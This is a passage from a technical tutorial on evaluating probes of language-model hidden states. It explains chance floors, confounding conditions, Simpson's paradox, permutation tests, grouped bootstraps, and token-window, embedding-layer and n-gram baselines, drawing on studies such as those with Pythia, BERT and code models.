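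Balanced metrics can even create a problem that accuracy doesn't have. Take the two conditions with 90 and 60 percent positives, where knowing the condition does not help accuracy at all. A classifier that answers "yes" only in the first condition finds 60 percent of all positives and correctly rejects 80 percent of all negatives. Its pooled balanced accuracy and its pooled AUROC are both 0.70, although it can't tell any two items in the same condition apart. In general, if P is the pooled proportion of positives, the best balanced accuracy obtainable from the condition alone is

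½ Σ_c w_c max(p_c / P, (1 − p_c) / (1 − P))

If a probe detects only which condition an item belongs to, its pooled AUROC is 0.50 only if every condition has the same proportion of positives. To remove the effect of differing proportions, researchers have to compute the metric within each condition and then average the results. For AUROC, this means comparing each positive item only with negatives from its own condition.

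### How the better probe can get the lower pooled score

Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two probes. Suppose that researchers test probes X and Y on separate sets of 1,000 items, and that the sets contain the same two conditions in different amounts:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe X | 0.92 on 900 items | 0.60 on 100 items | 0.888 |
| Probe Y | 0.95 on 100 items | 0.70 on 900 items | 0.725 |

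Probe Y is more accurate than probe X in both conditions, yet its pooled accuracy is 16 points lower because nine tenths of its items come from the harder condition. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can't happen when both probes are tested on the same mix of conditions. With the two conditions weighted equally, X scores 0.76 and Y scores 0.825. Y also scores higher under any other weighting applied to both probes.

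Computing the correct floor for each test set would have indicated a problem. If the most common label makes up 90 percent of condition 1 and 50 percent of condition 2, the floor is 0.86 for X's test set and 0.54 for Y's. Probe X's accuracy is then 0.028 above its floor, and probe Y's is 0.185 above.

The mix of items can easily differ when the model's own behavior determines which items are scored. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, study how often a probe recovers the right answer on trials that the model gets wrong. In one set of 400 trials per checkpoint, Pythia-1.4B, a model with public training checkpoints, made 330 errors early in training and 272 at the end. If the later errors are mostly on harder trials, the probe's score on errors could fall even if the probe became more accurate on every kind of trial. With a shift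 toward easier trials, the score could rise even if the probe became less accurate on every kind. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, treat comparisons between two model sizes as unpaired because the models fail in different attempts.

It is best to test both probes, X and Y, on the same items. If that is impossible, researchers can average each probe's scores across conditions using the same weights for both. If X is better in one condition and Y in the other, the overall ranking depends on the weights, so a single ranking is not very informative.

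### Chance depends on the possible answers

When a probe chooses among many values, its chance level depends on which values a guesser would consider. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, the prompt assigns a task word to each of several names, adds distracting words, and then asks for one name's task. There are 25 possible words, so a guess from the whole vocabulary is right 4 percent of the time. But with six names in the prompt, only six words are plausible, and a guess among those is right 16.7 percent of the time.

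A probe on the final layer of Pythia-1.4B reaches about 38 percent accuracy, which is 9.6 times vocabulary chance and 2.3 times present-set chance. Present-set chance, the stricter baseline, is the relevant one because a classifier that detects which words occur in the prompt, but not which name each belongs to, will already reach 16.7 percent.

For real programs, the choice of chance level can determine whether probes beat chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the reference solutions of two Python benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, recorded the final values of variables, and probed four code models for these values. Vocabulary chance was 10 percent. Three of the four models scored 2.8 to 3.7 times this level, passing the threshold of twice chance that the researchers had set in advance. However, guessing among the values present in the program is right about 31 percent of the time. The scores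 were only 0.9 to 1.2 times that level, and the 95 percent interval included it for all four models. The probe favoured the executed value over the most recent one, 25 to 12 percent, so it was not just repeating the latest value. But the results do not establish more than an ability to tell which values were present in the program.

Multiples of chance also don't show how much room a probe had to improve. A perfect probe scores 10 times chance when chance is 10 percent, but only 3.2 times chance when chance is 31 percent. An accuracy of 37 percent is 30 percent of the way from vocabulary chance (10 percent) to a perfect score, but only 9 percent of the way from present-set chance (31 percent).

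If programs contain different numbers of values, each program is its own condition, and the floor is the average of 1/K over programs, where K is the number of values in a program. This is higher than one divided by the average K. For two programs with 2 and 10 values, the average of 1/2 and 1/10 is 30 percent, while one divided by the average K, which is 6, is 17 percent. Averaging 1/K still assumes that all the values in a program are equally likely to be correct. In real code, the last value written may be right more often than the others, and a lexical baseline that always picks it would then score above the floor.

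Ravulapalli and Chadha ran two other tests in which the text contained a tempting alternative to the correct answer. In a task about the contents of boxes, probes recovered the initial contents in 54 to 87 percent of cases but the current contents in only 0 to 29 percent. On a benchmark that asks for a program's output, probes decoded the given input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the computed output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. The output-prediction result is inconclusive because it is based on only 7 to 12 errors per model, far fewer than the 40 the researchers had required beforehand.

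Probes can pass the stricter comparison. In a separate experiment, models had to track a variable through Python programs whose text did not contain the correct value. On examples the models got wrong, probes of six models recovered that value at 5.8 to 9.3 times present-set chance. None of these probes did better than its model's own output scores.

### Conversation families and trace lengths

A condition that comes from how researchers built the data can be hard to notice. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) study whether an assistant should speak up during a group conversation, and probe Qwen3-8B for its decision. Only about 13 percent of the moments in their data call for speaking. Those moments come from scenarios written around a gap in the group's knowledge, such as a factual error, whereas many of the silent moments come from ordinary background dialogue. A probe trained on the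 mixture could separate the two kinds of conversation without detecting any decision.

Mendi and Bent therefore repeated the analysis within families. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 (SD 0.034), while a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation scored 0.631 (SD 0.053). They conclude that mixed data make the decision look more decodable at this stage than it is, and that the text explains much of the remaining decodability.

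After the written reasoning, the within-family AUROC rose to 0.976, far above the text classifier's. But by then the model had also processed its own reasoning, which may state the decision and which the text classifier did not receive.

The main confounder in Subhnil and colleagues' work is the length of a reasoning trace, a written attempt at a mathematics problem. Some incorrect attempts can still be corrected up to a certain step, after which almost no continuation reaches the right answer. The researchers located this step by sampling continuations from many points in each trace, which takes a lot of compute, and then tested whether probes could identify it from the hidden states.

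These steps tend to come late. The median position is 70 percent of the way through a trace for a model with 4 billion parameters and 75 percent for one with 8 billion. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compare the probes with a length rule:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The length rule predicts the target step from L, the number of steps in the trace, and f, a single number fitted on other problems. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the target. In a trace of 20 steps, a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time for a typical target. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step averaged 46.3 percent, which is above that chance level but slightly below the length rule's 46.9 percent. For the larger model, two versions of a probe trained on the success rates of continuations scored 42.9 and 40.5 percent, while the rule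 scored 50.3 percent.

The probe for the smaller model did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, but all the runs used the same test problems, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.4 points, so the probe could still have a small advantage. Averaging the predictions of five runs gave the probe a lead of 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. For a second training variant, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. Subhnil and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect something besides length, and suspect that noisy labels limit how much it can raise the score. Their suspicion is plausible because they estimated each label from only a few continuations per point.

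### Reporting, matching and holding out conditions

The simplest remedy is to report the number of items, the class proportions, the floor and the probe's score for each condition. If a_c is the probe's accuracy in condition c and m_c is the share of the most common label there, the pooled difference is a weighted average of the separate ones:

A − F = Σ_c w_c (a_c − m_c)

where A is the pooled accuracy. A positive average may hide a condition in which the probe does worse than a constant answer, which is why the separate rows matter. But the rows can be very noisy. For 30 items and an accuracy of 70 percent, the 95 percent interval extends about 16 points in each direction. With dozens of such conditions, some will look impressive by luck.

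Another option is to match the class priors across conditions, so that knowing the condition no longer helps predict the class. Balancing the data set as a whole is not enough, as the example with two sources shows. Matching in that example means keeping 100 gatherers and 100 steppers from each source, which discards 1,600 of the 2,000 variables. Weighting the items instead keeps them all and is equivalent to computing balanced accuracy within each source, but the 200 rare items then carry half of the total weight, so the result is less precise than it would be with 2,000 equally weighted items.

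Researchers who generate their own data can avoid the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha redraw the names and task words for each trial, so the task can't be predicted from the name. With real code, researchers can match only on conditions that someone has recorded. Priors may be equal across two programming languages but differ across the projects within them.

Training a probe on balanced data also makes it predict the positive class too often when positives are rare. Mendi and Bent observed a similar shift when they raised the share of positives in their fine-tuning data from 13 to 50 percent. Macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.455 to 0.357 on test data with the original proportions. AUROC was 0.637 before any fine-tuning and 0.66 after training on the balanced data, so the model ranked examples about as well as before and had mainly changed its cut-off.

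Researchers can also hold out whole conditions, training on some sources and testing on others. A probe that has memorised which source contains mostly gatherers can't apply this to a new source. Loconte and colleagues estimate that deception classifiers cross-validated within a data set average 81.1 percent accuracy, while those tested on a different data set average 76.4 percent. Researchers should still compute the metric within the new source, because its class proportions may differ. In the extreme case of training on source A and testing on source B, the accuracy of always answering "gatherer" drops from 90 percent to 10 percent.

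A probe can fail on a new condition even when the hidden states contain the information. Mendi and Bent trained probes on three-line contexts, and these performed near chance on full conversations. New probes trained on the full conversations found the same broad pattern, so the hidden states contained the information in both cases, but the direction that worked for the three-line contexts did not work for the full conversations.

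Related items, such as variants of the same word, should also be kept on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed the output matrix of a small language model, which has one row per token, for word categories such as animals. When they split the tokens at random, 37 percent of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set, as with "dog" and "Dog". Keeping variants together lowered the median balanced accuracy at the end of training from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, then stayed at 0.50 throughout training, so its success under the random split had come entirely from variants.

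Subhnil and colleagues found that this kind of leakage can change a conclusion while barely changing the main score. When they split by trace, 97.6 percent of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. For the smaller model, a probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.817 with this split and 0.814 with a split by problem. But the estimated difference in how often the probe missed two types of failure was 8.5 points with the split by trace and 3.7 with the split by problem. They had decided beforehand to count only differences above 8 points as an effect.

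### Permutation tests and intervals

A permutation test asks whether a score could have arisen without any link between items and labels. Researchers shuffle the labels, retrain and retest the probe, and repeat this B times. If b of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

The ones are added because the real labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the items, the real run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 runs, so it comes first with probability 1 / (B + 1).

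The shuffling method determines what the test can rule out. In the example with two sources, shuffling across the whole data set removes the link between source and role. The shuffled runs then score around 50 percent, so a probe that recognises only the source looks highly significant. Shuffling within each source keeps 900 gatherers in source A and 100 in source B, so the shuffled probes can also learn the source and reach about 90 percent, and the original probe no longer stands out.

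He and colleagues shuffled labels within groups of tokens that were similar in frequency, length and other surface properties. They used 20 permutations per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, and the real score had to exceed all 20 shuffled scores to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. This test is weak when there are many comparisons. With 35 categories, between one and two would pass by chance on average, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would require at least 699 permutations. He and colleagues treat the 20 permutations as a check for confounding. All 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from an early point in training, far more than chance would produce. In another analysis, they used 200 random draws, which lowered the smallest possible p-value to 1/201, or about 0.005.

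When conditions are small, running more permutations can't lower the p-value below a fixed minimum. Two conditions with one positive and three negatives each allow only 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements, so the minimum is 1/16. If all items in a condition have the same label, shuffling within it changes nothing. Variables from the same file may have related labels, and shuffling them individually destroys that relation along with the one being tested.

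Shuffled runs can also show that the nominal chance level is too low. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to identify which of five types of help a conversation called for. Balanced accuracy should be 0.20 by chance, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. The probe trained on the true labels scored 0.506 before the model's reasoning and 0.335 after it. The later score is 0.135 above the nominal chance level but only about 0.045 above the shuffled result. Picking the best of many layers could cause such an excess, since the highest of several chance scores is usually above their average.

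Researchers need a confidence interval to show how far a probe is above the floor, because a p-value doesn't measure that distance. The usual formula makes the interval too narrow when items come in groups. If each group has m items and the correlation between the outcomes of two items in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, with 2,000 variables from 100 files, 20 in each, and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The data then give about as much information as 417 independent variables, and the interval should be 2.2 times as wide.

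A grouped bootstrap accounts for this. It randomly draws as many files as the original set contains, with replacement, includes all the variables from each drawn file, and recomputes the difference between the probe and the floor. The middle 95 percent of the differences from a thousand or more repetitions form the interval. Subhnil and colleagues resample problems in this way and score the probe and the length rule on the same traces in each repetition. Resampling the difference is important because some test sets are easier for both methods, and separate intervals would count this shared variation twice.

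The interval covers only the sources of variation that the researchers resample. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that one of their intervals accounts for the choice of test trials but not for new training seeds or prompt templates. Resampling whole conditions would show whether a result holds for new languages or sources, but studies rarely have enough conditions. Three conditions allow only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same condition three times. A study with three programming languages can therefore give a reasonable interval for those languages but can barely give one for programming languages in general.

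A probe may beat the chance floor because of a token that differs between items in the same condition, such as a digit after `+=`. Shuffling labels within conditions can't rule this out, even with many conditions and a precise interval.

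## Experiments on local context: token windows and embedding layers

Most probes receive one hidden state at a time. Language models mix information about neighbouring words into each state, so a probe might recover those words and learn a grammatical task from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) made this argument in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. They doubted the common assumption that a probe can't work out relations between words on its own, and that a high score must therefore reflect structure the model has already encoded.

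### How much of the surrounding text one vector contains

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested two early language models, BERT and ELMo, which use the text on both sides of a word. Given the vector of one word, a probe predicted the word at a fixed distance from it. They trained seven probes, one for each offset from three words before to three words after, including the word itself. Each probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, was trained on 43,124 examples and chose from 8,282 possible words.

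| Word to predict | BERT, best layer (%) | ELMo, input embeddings (%) | ELMo, layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8 | 85.0 | 81.5 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 12.1 | 43.7 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 11.3 | 43.9 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |

At BERT's layer 0, where the vectors contain no context yet, the probes predicted neighbouring words with only 6 to 12 percent accuracy. That is about what one can guess from the word alone, since some words often occur together. The scores in the higher layers therefore come mostly from context the model has mixed in. These scores probably understate how useful that context is to a probe, because predicting "walks" instead of "walked" counts as an error here, even though it would be nearly as good for many grammatical tasks.

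Single hidden states of newer models contain traces of much longer passages. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructs a text from the hidden state of its last token at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) with the original was about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens and 0.36 for texts of 64. Some of this overlap may come from the decoding model, which can guess common words. With a smaller Llama model, word overlap fell to 0.30 for texts of 128 and 256 tokens, but the topic-preservation score stayed at 0.68 or higher. A probe on one state may therefore have access to the exact wording nearby and the general subject of everything before it.

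A text's hidden states together contain even more information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same set of hidden states. The proof supports Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that the text is recoverable in principle.

### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann turned their finding into a null hypothesis for probing studies, the context-only hypothesis. It holds that a probe learns its task using only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in a model's vectors should be able to reject it, and that the usual baselines are not enough:

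| Baseline | Why a probe can beat it using only neighbouring words |
|---|---|
| Random embeddings, one per word | They contain no neighbours and test only whether the probe can memorise words |
| Random targets, as in control tasks | They also test only memorisation |
| The model's embedding layer | It contains the word itself but no neighbours |
| An untrained encoder | It mixes in neighbours, but a trained model may store them in a more usable form |

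The untrained encoder comes closest, because its vectors can contain the same words as the trained model's. But Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that the two models may compress the context differently or preserve different parts of it. They doubt that any baseline can settle the matter until researchers fully understand what the vectors contain.

Limiting the probe's training data, to make it rely more on what the model has already computed, did not help either. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words. With up to 1,024 training examples, the probes were more accurate on BERT's embedding layer than on layer 6, the best layer with more data. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes on the embedding layer learned the simplest relations faster, such as the one between a noun and its article. The word "the"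 is easy to recognise in that layer and almost determines the label.

Vector length also affected the comparison. ELMo's embeddings have half as many dimensions as its layer 1, and probes on the embeddings scored lower than probes on layer 1 at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the embedding probes scored higher than the layer 1 probes with up to about 2,000 training examples. With all the training data, the embedding probes reached about 73 percent with or without the copy, compared with 86 percent for layer 1.

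The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why probes for parts of speech do best in low layers and probes for sentence structure do best in middle layers. Several studies found this pattern, and some researchers compared it to the stages of a traditional language-processing system. In BERT, however, the probes recovered adjacent words best at layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away best at layers 5 and 6. Probes for a task that depends on more distant words could therefore do best in a later layer even if the model encoded no grammar.

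Giving a classifier the neighbouring words themselves is a more direct test than any of the four baselines. If this token-window baseline matches the probe, the neighbouring words are enough to explain the probe's score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a baseline with a window of one token. The probe reads Pythia-410M's representation of the last token before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Always giving the more common answer is right 66.9 percent of the time, a classifier that sees only the last token reaches 84.7 percent, and the probe reaches about 93 percent. The last token alone accounts for about two thirds of the probe's lead over the majority answer.

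The choice of sentences may explain why one token is so informative. Each sentence has at least one noun between subject and verb that differs in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Researchers choose such sentences because relying on the nearest noun gives the wrong answer, but when every sentence is of this kind, a classifier can often succeed by answering the opposite of the last noun's number.

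The probe's remaining lead of about 8 points shows that it uses more than the last token, but the additional information may still come from the token before that. Even a probe that beats a wide window does not refute the strictest form of the context-only hypothesis, because the hidden state may contain words from outside the window or represent the words inside it in a way that is easier to learn from. If the vectors for "cabinet" and "cupboard" are similar, for instance, a probe can apply what it learned about one to the other, while a classifier that treats them as unrelated symbols can't. The baseline gets the same advantage if its input is the model's input embeddings for all the tokens in the window, joined end to end.

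### Building a token-window baseline

If a probe reads the hidden state at position t of a left-to-right model, the baseline should receive only the k tokens ending at position t. With k = 1, it receives only the probed token. For a bidirectional model such as BERT, the window should include tokens on both sides of t.

The features must record where each token is, or the baseline could not distinguish `a - b` from `b - a`. The simplest approach is a yes-or-no feature for each combination of token and distance, such as "`+=` is one place before the probed token". A logistic regression on these features computes

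p = σ(b + w₀[x_t] + w₁[x_(t−1)] + … + w_(k−1)[x_(t−k+1)])

where x_t is the token at position t, and w_j[v] is the weight for finding token v at a distance of j places. A token that never occurs at some distance in the training data has no useful weight there. For variable names, it therefore helps to add short character sequences as features, so that the baseline can recognise `row_count` after training on `count`.

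The baseline needs the same labels, split and metric as the probe, and equally careful tuning. If researchers choose the best of 30 layers for the probe but run the baseline once with default settings, part of the difference in scores will come from the extra choices made for the probe. They should tune the baseline's penalty on large weights over a wide range and select k on the same validation data they use to select the layer.

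To find k, one trains the baseline with windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more tokens until the score stops rising. A longer window cannot contain less information, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra position can add as many as 50,000 weights, so the measured score may eventually fall. A plateau means that this classifier, trained on this much data, gains nothing from a longer window, though a better classifier might still benefit from more distant tokens.

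For the loops with `total` and `count`, suppose that the probe reads the last token of the line that updates the variable:

| k | Gatherer | Stepper | New difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x` | `2` | A name or a digit |
| 2 | `+= x` | `+= 2` | None |
| 3 | `total += x` | `count += 2` | The variable's name |

One token is enough to classify both loops correctly here, so a probe's success on them is not evidence of anything more. If the probe instead reads the state at `total` or `count` in the same line, the one-token window contains only the variable name, and neither the probe nor the baseline has access to the digit.

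A harder pair has identical update lines:

```python
step = 2
a = 0
for x in (4, 1, 7):
    a += step

step = 2
a = 0
for step in (4, 1, 7):
    a += step
```

In the first loop `a` is a stepper, because `step` stays at 2. In the second it is a gatherer, because `step` takes a new value on each pass. The last three tokens are `a += step` in both, so with equal numbers of the two loops, no classifier with k = 3 can exceed 50 percent accuracy. If the line break and the indentation count as one token each, the window has to reach back 15 tokens to include the name after `for`, where the loops differ.

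The 50 percent limit follows from the chance-floor formula, with each distinct window treated as a separate condition. In real code, most windows of more than a few tokens occur only once, so the formula is no use and researchers have to train a classifier instead.

As in conditional probing, the type of classifier also matters. Suppose the names vary across a large data set, and the variable is a gatherer exactly when the last token matches the name after `for`. A logistic regression that treats each position separately can't express this rule. If every name is equally common in both positions and both classes, its accuracy will stay near 50 percent however wide the window is. A baseline with an extra feature for matching tokens would solve the task. A probe that beats only the simpler baseline may therefore be detecting a repeated name rather than following the values through the loop.

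### What an embedding-layer readout controls

An embedding-layer probe at one position has access only to the token there, but it can generalise to words absent from its training data because related words often have similar input embeddings. At the end of the update line, it can distinguish the two original loops because one ends in `x` and the other in `2`. In the harder pair, both lines end in `step`, so the probe can do no better than chance.

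The token alone is nearly enough to predict a word's part of speech. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3-8B on English text and found an accuracy of 0.88 at the embedding layer and 0.92 at layer 30. Their main experiment probed sparse features computed from layer 30 and also reached 0.88, compared with 0.54 when each word had a random label. This difference shows that the probe wasn't simply memorising a tag for each word. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from it that lexical identity plays a minor role, but the embedding-layer result suggests otherwise, since a probe without any context does as well as the main probe.

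A probe's lead over the embedding layer is also easy to misread. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment on dependency labels, ELMo's layer 1 beat the embeddings by 13 points. This lead shows that context helps, but the useful context may be only the adjacent words. Testing this would require comparing layer 1 with a window around each of the two words in the dependency.

### How averaging changes the baseline

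When researchers average hidden states over a whole text, an embedding-layer readout no longer depends on just one token. *From Encoding to Generation*, the study of emotion classification, used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over all the tokens in each description. At the embedding layer, this gives an average of the words' vectors, so the probe unsurprisingly scored almost the same as the TF-IDF classifier.

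The best probe's lead of 9 points over TF-IDF amounts to 72 more correct answers on the test set of 800 descriptions. With only 80 training examples per emotion instead of 320, the probe still scored 58.7 percent, above the roughly 55 percent that both baselines reached with the full training set. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the amount of data, but it varied between pairs of emotions:

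| Pair | Probe (%) | TF-IDF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Angry or furious | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Devastated or sad | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Furious or grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 |

The probe has no advantage in separating "afraid" from "terrified". These labels may overlap so much that the descriptions contain little difference to detect. For "furious" and "grateful", the probe cuts the error rate from 12.5 to 2 percent. Some of that gain could come from word order, which the average of the embeddings discards. A text classifier with features for longer phrases might recover part of it.

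Averaging over tokens can also turn a chance-level baseline into a strong one. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. At the last token of the prompt, the layer-0 probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in all five model variants. When they averaged over all tokens, its AUROC was about 0.91.

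No processing has taken place at layer 0, so the difference must come from the text. The correct and incorrect versions of a problem end with the same token, which makes 0.500 inevitable for a probe that sees only that token's embedding. The average includes the wrong number:

average = (1/T) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

where e₁ to e_T are the embeddings of the T tokens. If two prompts of 50 tokens differ in one token, their averages differ by a fiftieth of the difference between the two embeddings. This is small, but a linear probe can compensate with larger weights. Goel and colleagues themselves note that the wrong values differ from the right ones in surface properties such as digits, units, size and length. They nevertheless explain the 0.91 by saying that the network had already processed the error, which cannot be true of its input embeddings.

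The best probes in deeper layers reached 0.980 to 0.997. They beat the last-token embedding baseline by close to 0.5, but the averaged-embedding baseline by less than 0.09. At the last token, probe scores rise by about 0.4 between layers 0 and 1, which Goel and colleagues also take as evidence that the signal comes from computation. But copying would produce the same rise, because a single attention layer can move information about the wrong number to the end of the prompt.

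Better evidence for an abstract error signal is that the probes transferred to unseen error types. Goel and colleagues trained them on four of five error types and tested them on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case. It ranged from 0.916 to 0.992 even for answers that were off by one, which are hard to recognise from their form. Training a text classifier on the same splits would show how much of this transfer the numbers and units explain.

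To avoid the trap, researchers can average the embeddings over exactly the tokens that they average for the probe.

### Holding out words and n-grams

When the same words occur in the training and test data, a probe can memorise a label for each word. One remedy is to split the data by type (distinct word or n-gram), so that no type appears in both sets. For code, this could mean training on some variable names and testing on others. Memorising that `count` is a stepper would then not help the probe on the test set.

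Wang and colleagues did this for pairs and triples of tokens, training probes to predict statistics such as the log probability of a token given the previous one. They assigned 80 percent of the distinct pairs to training and the rest to testing, then kept only the test pairs whose two tokens had both occurred in the training data. This left 451 of 1,035 pairs and, for triples, 3,004 of 7,518. The probe therefore can't have memorised the test combinations, and its errors can't be due to tokens absent from its training data.

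A split by pairs still lets the probe use what it knows about single tokens. Wang and colleagues separate the two contributions with the identity

log p(x_t | x_(t−1)) = log p(x_t) + PMI(x_t; x_(t−1))

The first term on the right is the token's overall frequency. The second, the pointwise mutual information, is the change in its log probability when one learns the previous token. The probes on Pythia-1B had the following R² scores on held-out types:

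| Context | Log probability | Contribution of the most distant token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | – |
| One previous token | 0.824 | 0.625 |
| Two previous tokens | 0.764 | 0.179 |

Probing the hidden states for three-token statistics gives a score of 0.764, but the score drops to 0.179 when the target is only what the most distant token contributes, so most of the higher score comes from shorter contexts. A similar check for programs would probe only for the part of a label that a smaller window does not explain.

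Different names can share tokens. A split by name can put `row_count` in the training data and `word_count` in the test data, even though both may contain the token `count`. A stricter split would keep all names with a common token on the same side. This would also make the test harder for a probe that relies on meaning, because the test names may differ from the training names in other ways. The baselines therefore have to use the same split.

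### Predictors that see only letters and length

Using different words for training and testing stops a probe from memorising each word's label, but general properties of words may still predict the label. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much such properties explain in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes used this split and predicted facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. The baseline was the best of several classifiers that saw only the word's length, the set of letters in it without their positions, or both, plus the letter in question if the task specified one. They excluded any predictor that fully determined the answer, such as length when the task was to predict length.

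Acharya and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a word's last letter with neutral sentences containing the same word, and probed the end of each. With three worked examples in the prompt, the neutral sentences appeared to retain 50 percent of the signal when measured from the majority baseline. The word-only baseline reversed that conclusion, showing that they retained none (−1 percent). The probes had been picking up information about the word's length and letters, which narrows down the last letter without identifying it. For example, a word made of the letters c, a and t must end in one of those three.

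When the task was to count how often a letter occurs in a word, removing one shortcut left others. A letter rarely occurs three times in a short word, so length alone predicted the count with 43.9 percent accuracy, compared with 31.1 percent for always giving the most common answer. Acharya and colleagues then balanced the lengths, but a word-only classifier still reached 61 percent. About half of the items with a count of three used the letter e, and a word without repeated letters can only have a count of one. After they removed these cues too, the baseline fell to 40.4 percent. Probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models, up from two with the original data.

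Part of the probes' signal for the last letter was already in the embeddings. At the word's last token in a neutral sentence, the probes scored 31 points above the word-only baseline, and 73 percent of that lead was present at layer 0. Some of the lead may reflect shared tokens, because the train-test split separated words but allowed them to have tokens in common.

### Lexical information in deeper layers

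These baselines are still needed when probing deeper layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form from the hidden states of 25 models. The accuracy of linear classifiers was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Small neural networks lost less accuracy, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe can't easily use. When linear classifiers predicted inflection, such as tense or number, their accuracy stayed at 0.9 or higher in nearly all cases.

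The decline is not always steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, predicted each input token from its own hidden state in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, rose somewhat, and fell again near the end. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025), token recovery was best in the middle layers of OPT, an older model, but declined gradually from the first layer to the last in RoBERTa-large. The models and measures differ too much to identify a depth at which lexical information is generally weakest.

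Wording can still influence the vectors when the score for token identity is low. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used similar words but had a different meaning. Errors, in which the paraphrase was not the closer of the two, were most common in the middle layers, where the tokens were also hardest to decode. Later layers produced fewer errors, but many remained on the harder of two test sets, even in models trained specifically to compare meanings. These models did well when the main object of a description changed, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed.

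## Studies of real code: whole-program n-gram models against probes

A left-to-right model's hidden state at the end of a program can contain information from every token in it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) probes the last token of the prompt for this reason. A window around that token might contain only a closing bracket and a line break. A probe can easily beat a baseline limited to that window by picking up the program's topic, style or length, or a keyword hundreds of tokens earlier.

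The programming language is one such cue. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on averaged hidden states could identify a program's language throughout the network. If a label is more common in one language than in another, recognizing the language is enough to raise a score pooled across languages.

Simple whole-program cues can be enough to score well on data sets for detecting security flaws. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a linear classifier on runs of three tokens outperformed VulDeePecker, a neural network 18 times its size. The data contained tokens that occurred in only one class, and the network was probably just combining them. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, matched state-of-the-art detectors with a classifier that saw only word counts. Yet they found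 that for more than 90 percent of the functions in the most popular data sets, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. For example, one function divides by `num_splits` and crashes only if another part of the program passes it a zero.

### Building the baseline

A whole-program baseline, like a token-window baseline, uses only the text up to the probed position. For a coding agent, that text includes the instructions, the output of earlier commands and the agent's own replies. If the probe uses an average of hidden states, the baseline should receive everything up to the last token in the average.

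The researcher then counts n-grams. The line `total += x` contains three single tokens, the pairs `total +=` and `+= x`, and one triple. The name `total` contains the character triples `tot`, `ota` and `tal`. Token runs of length one to three and character runs of length two to five are a reasonable start.

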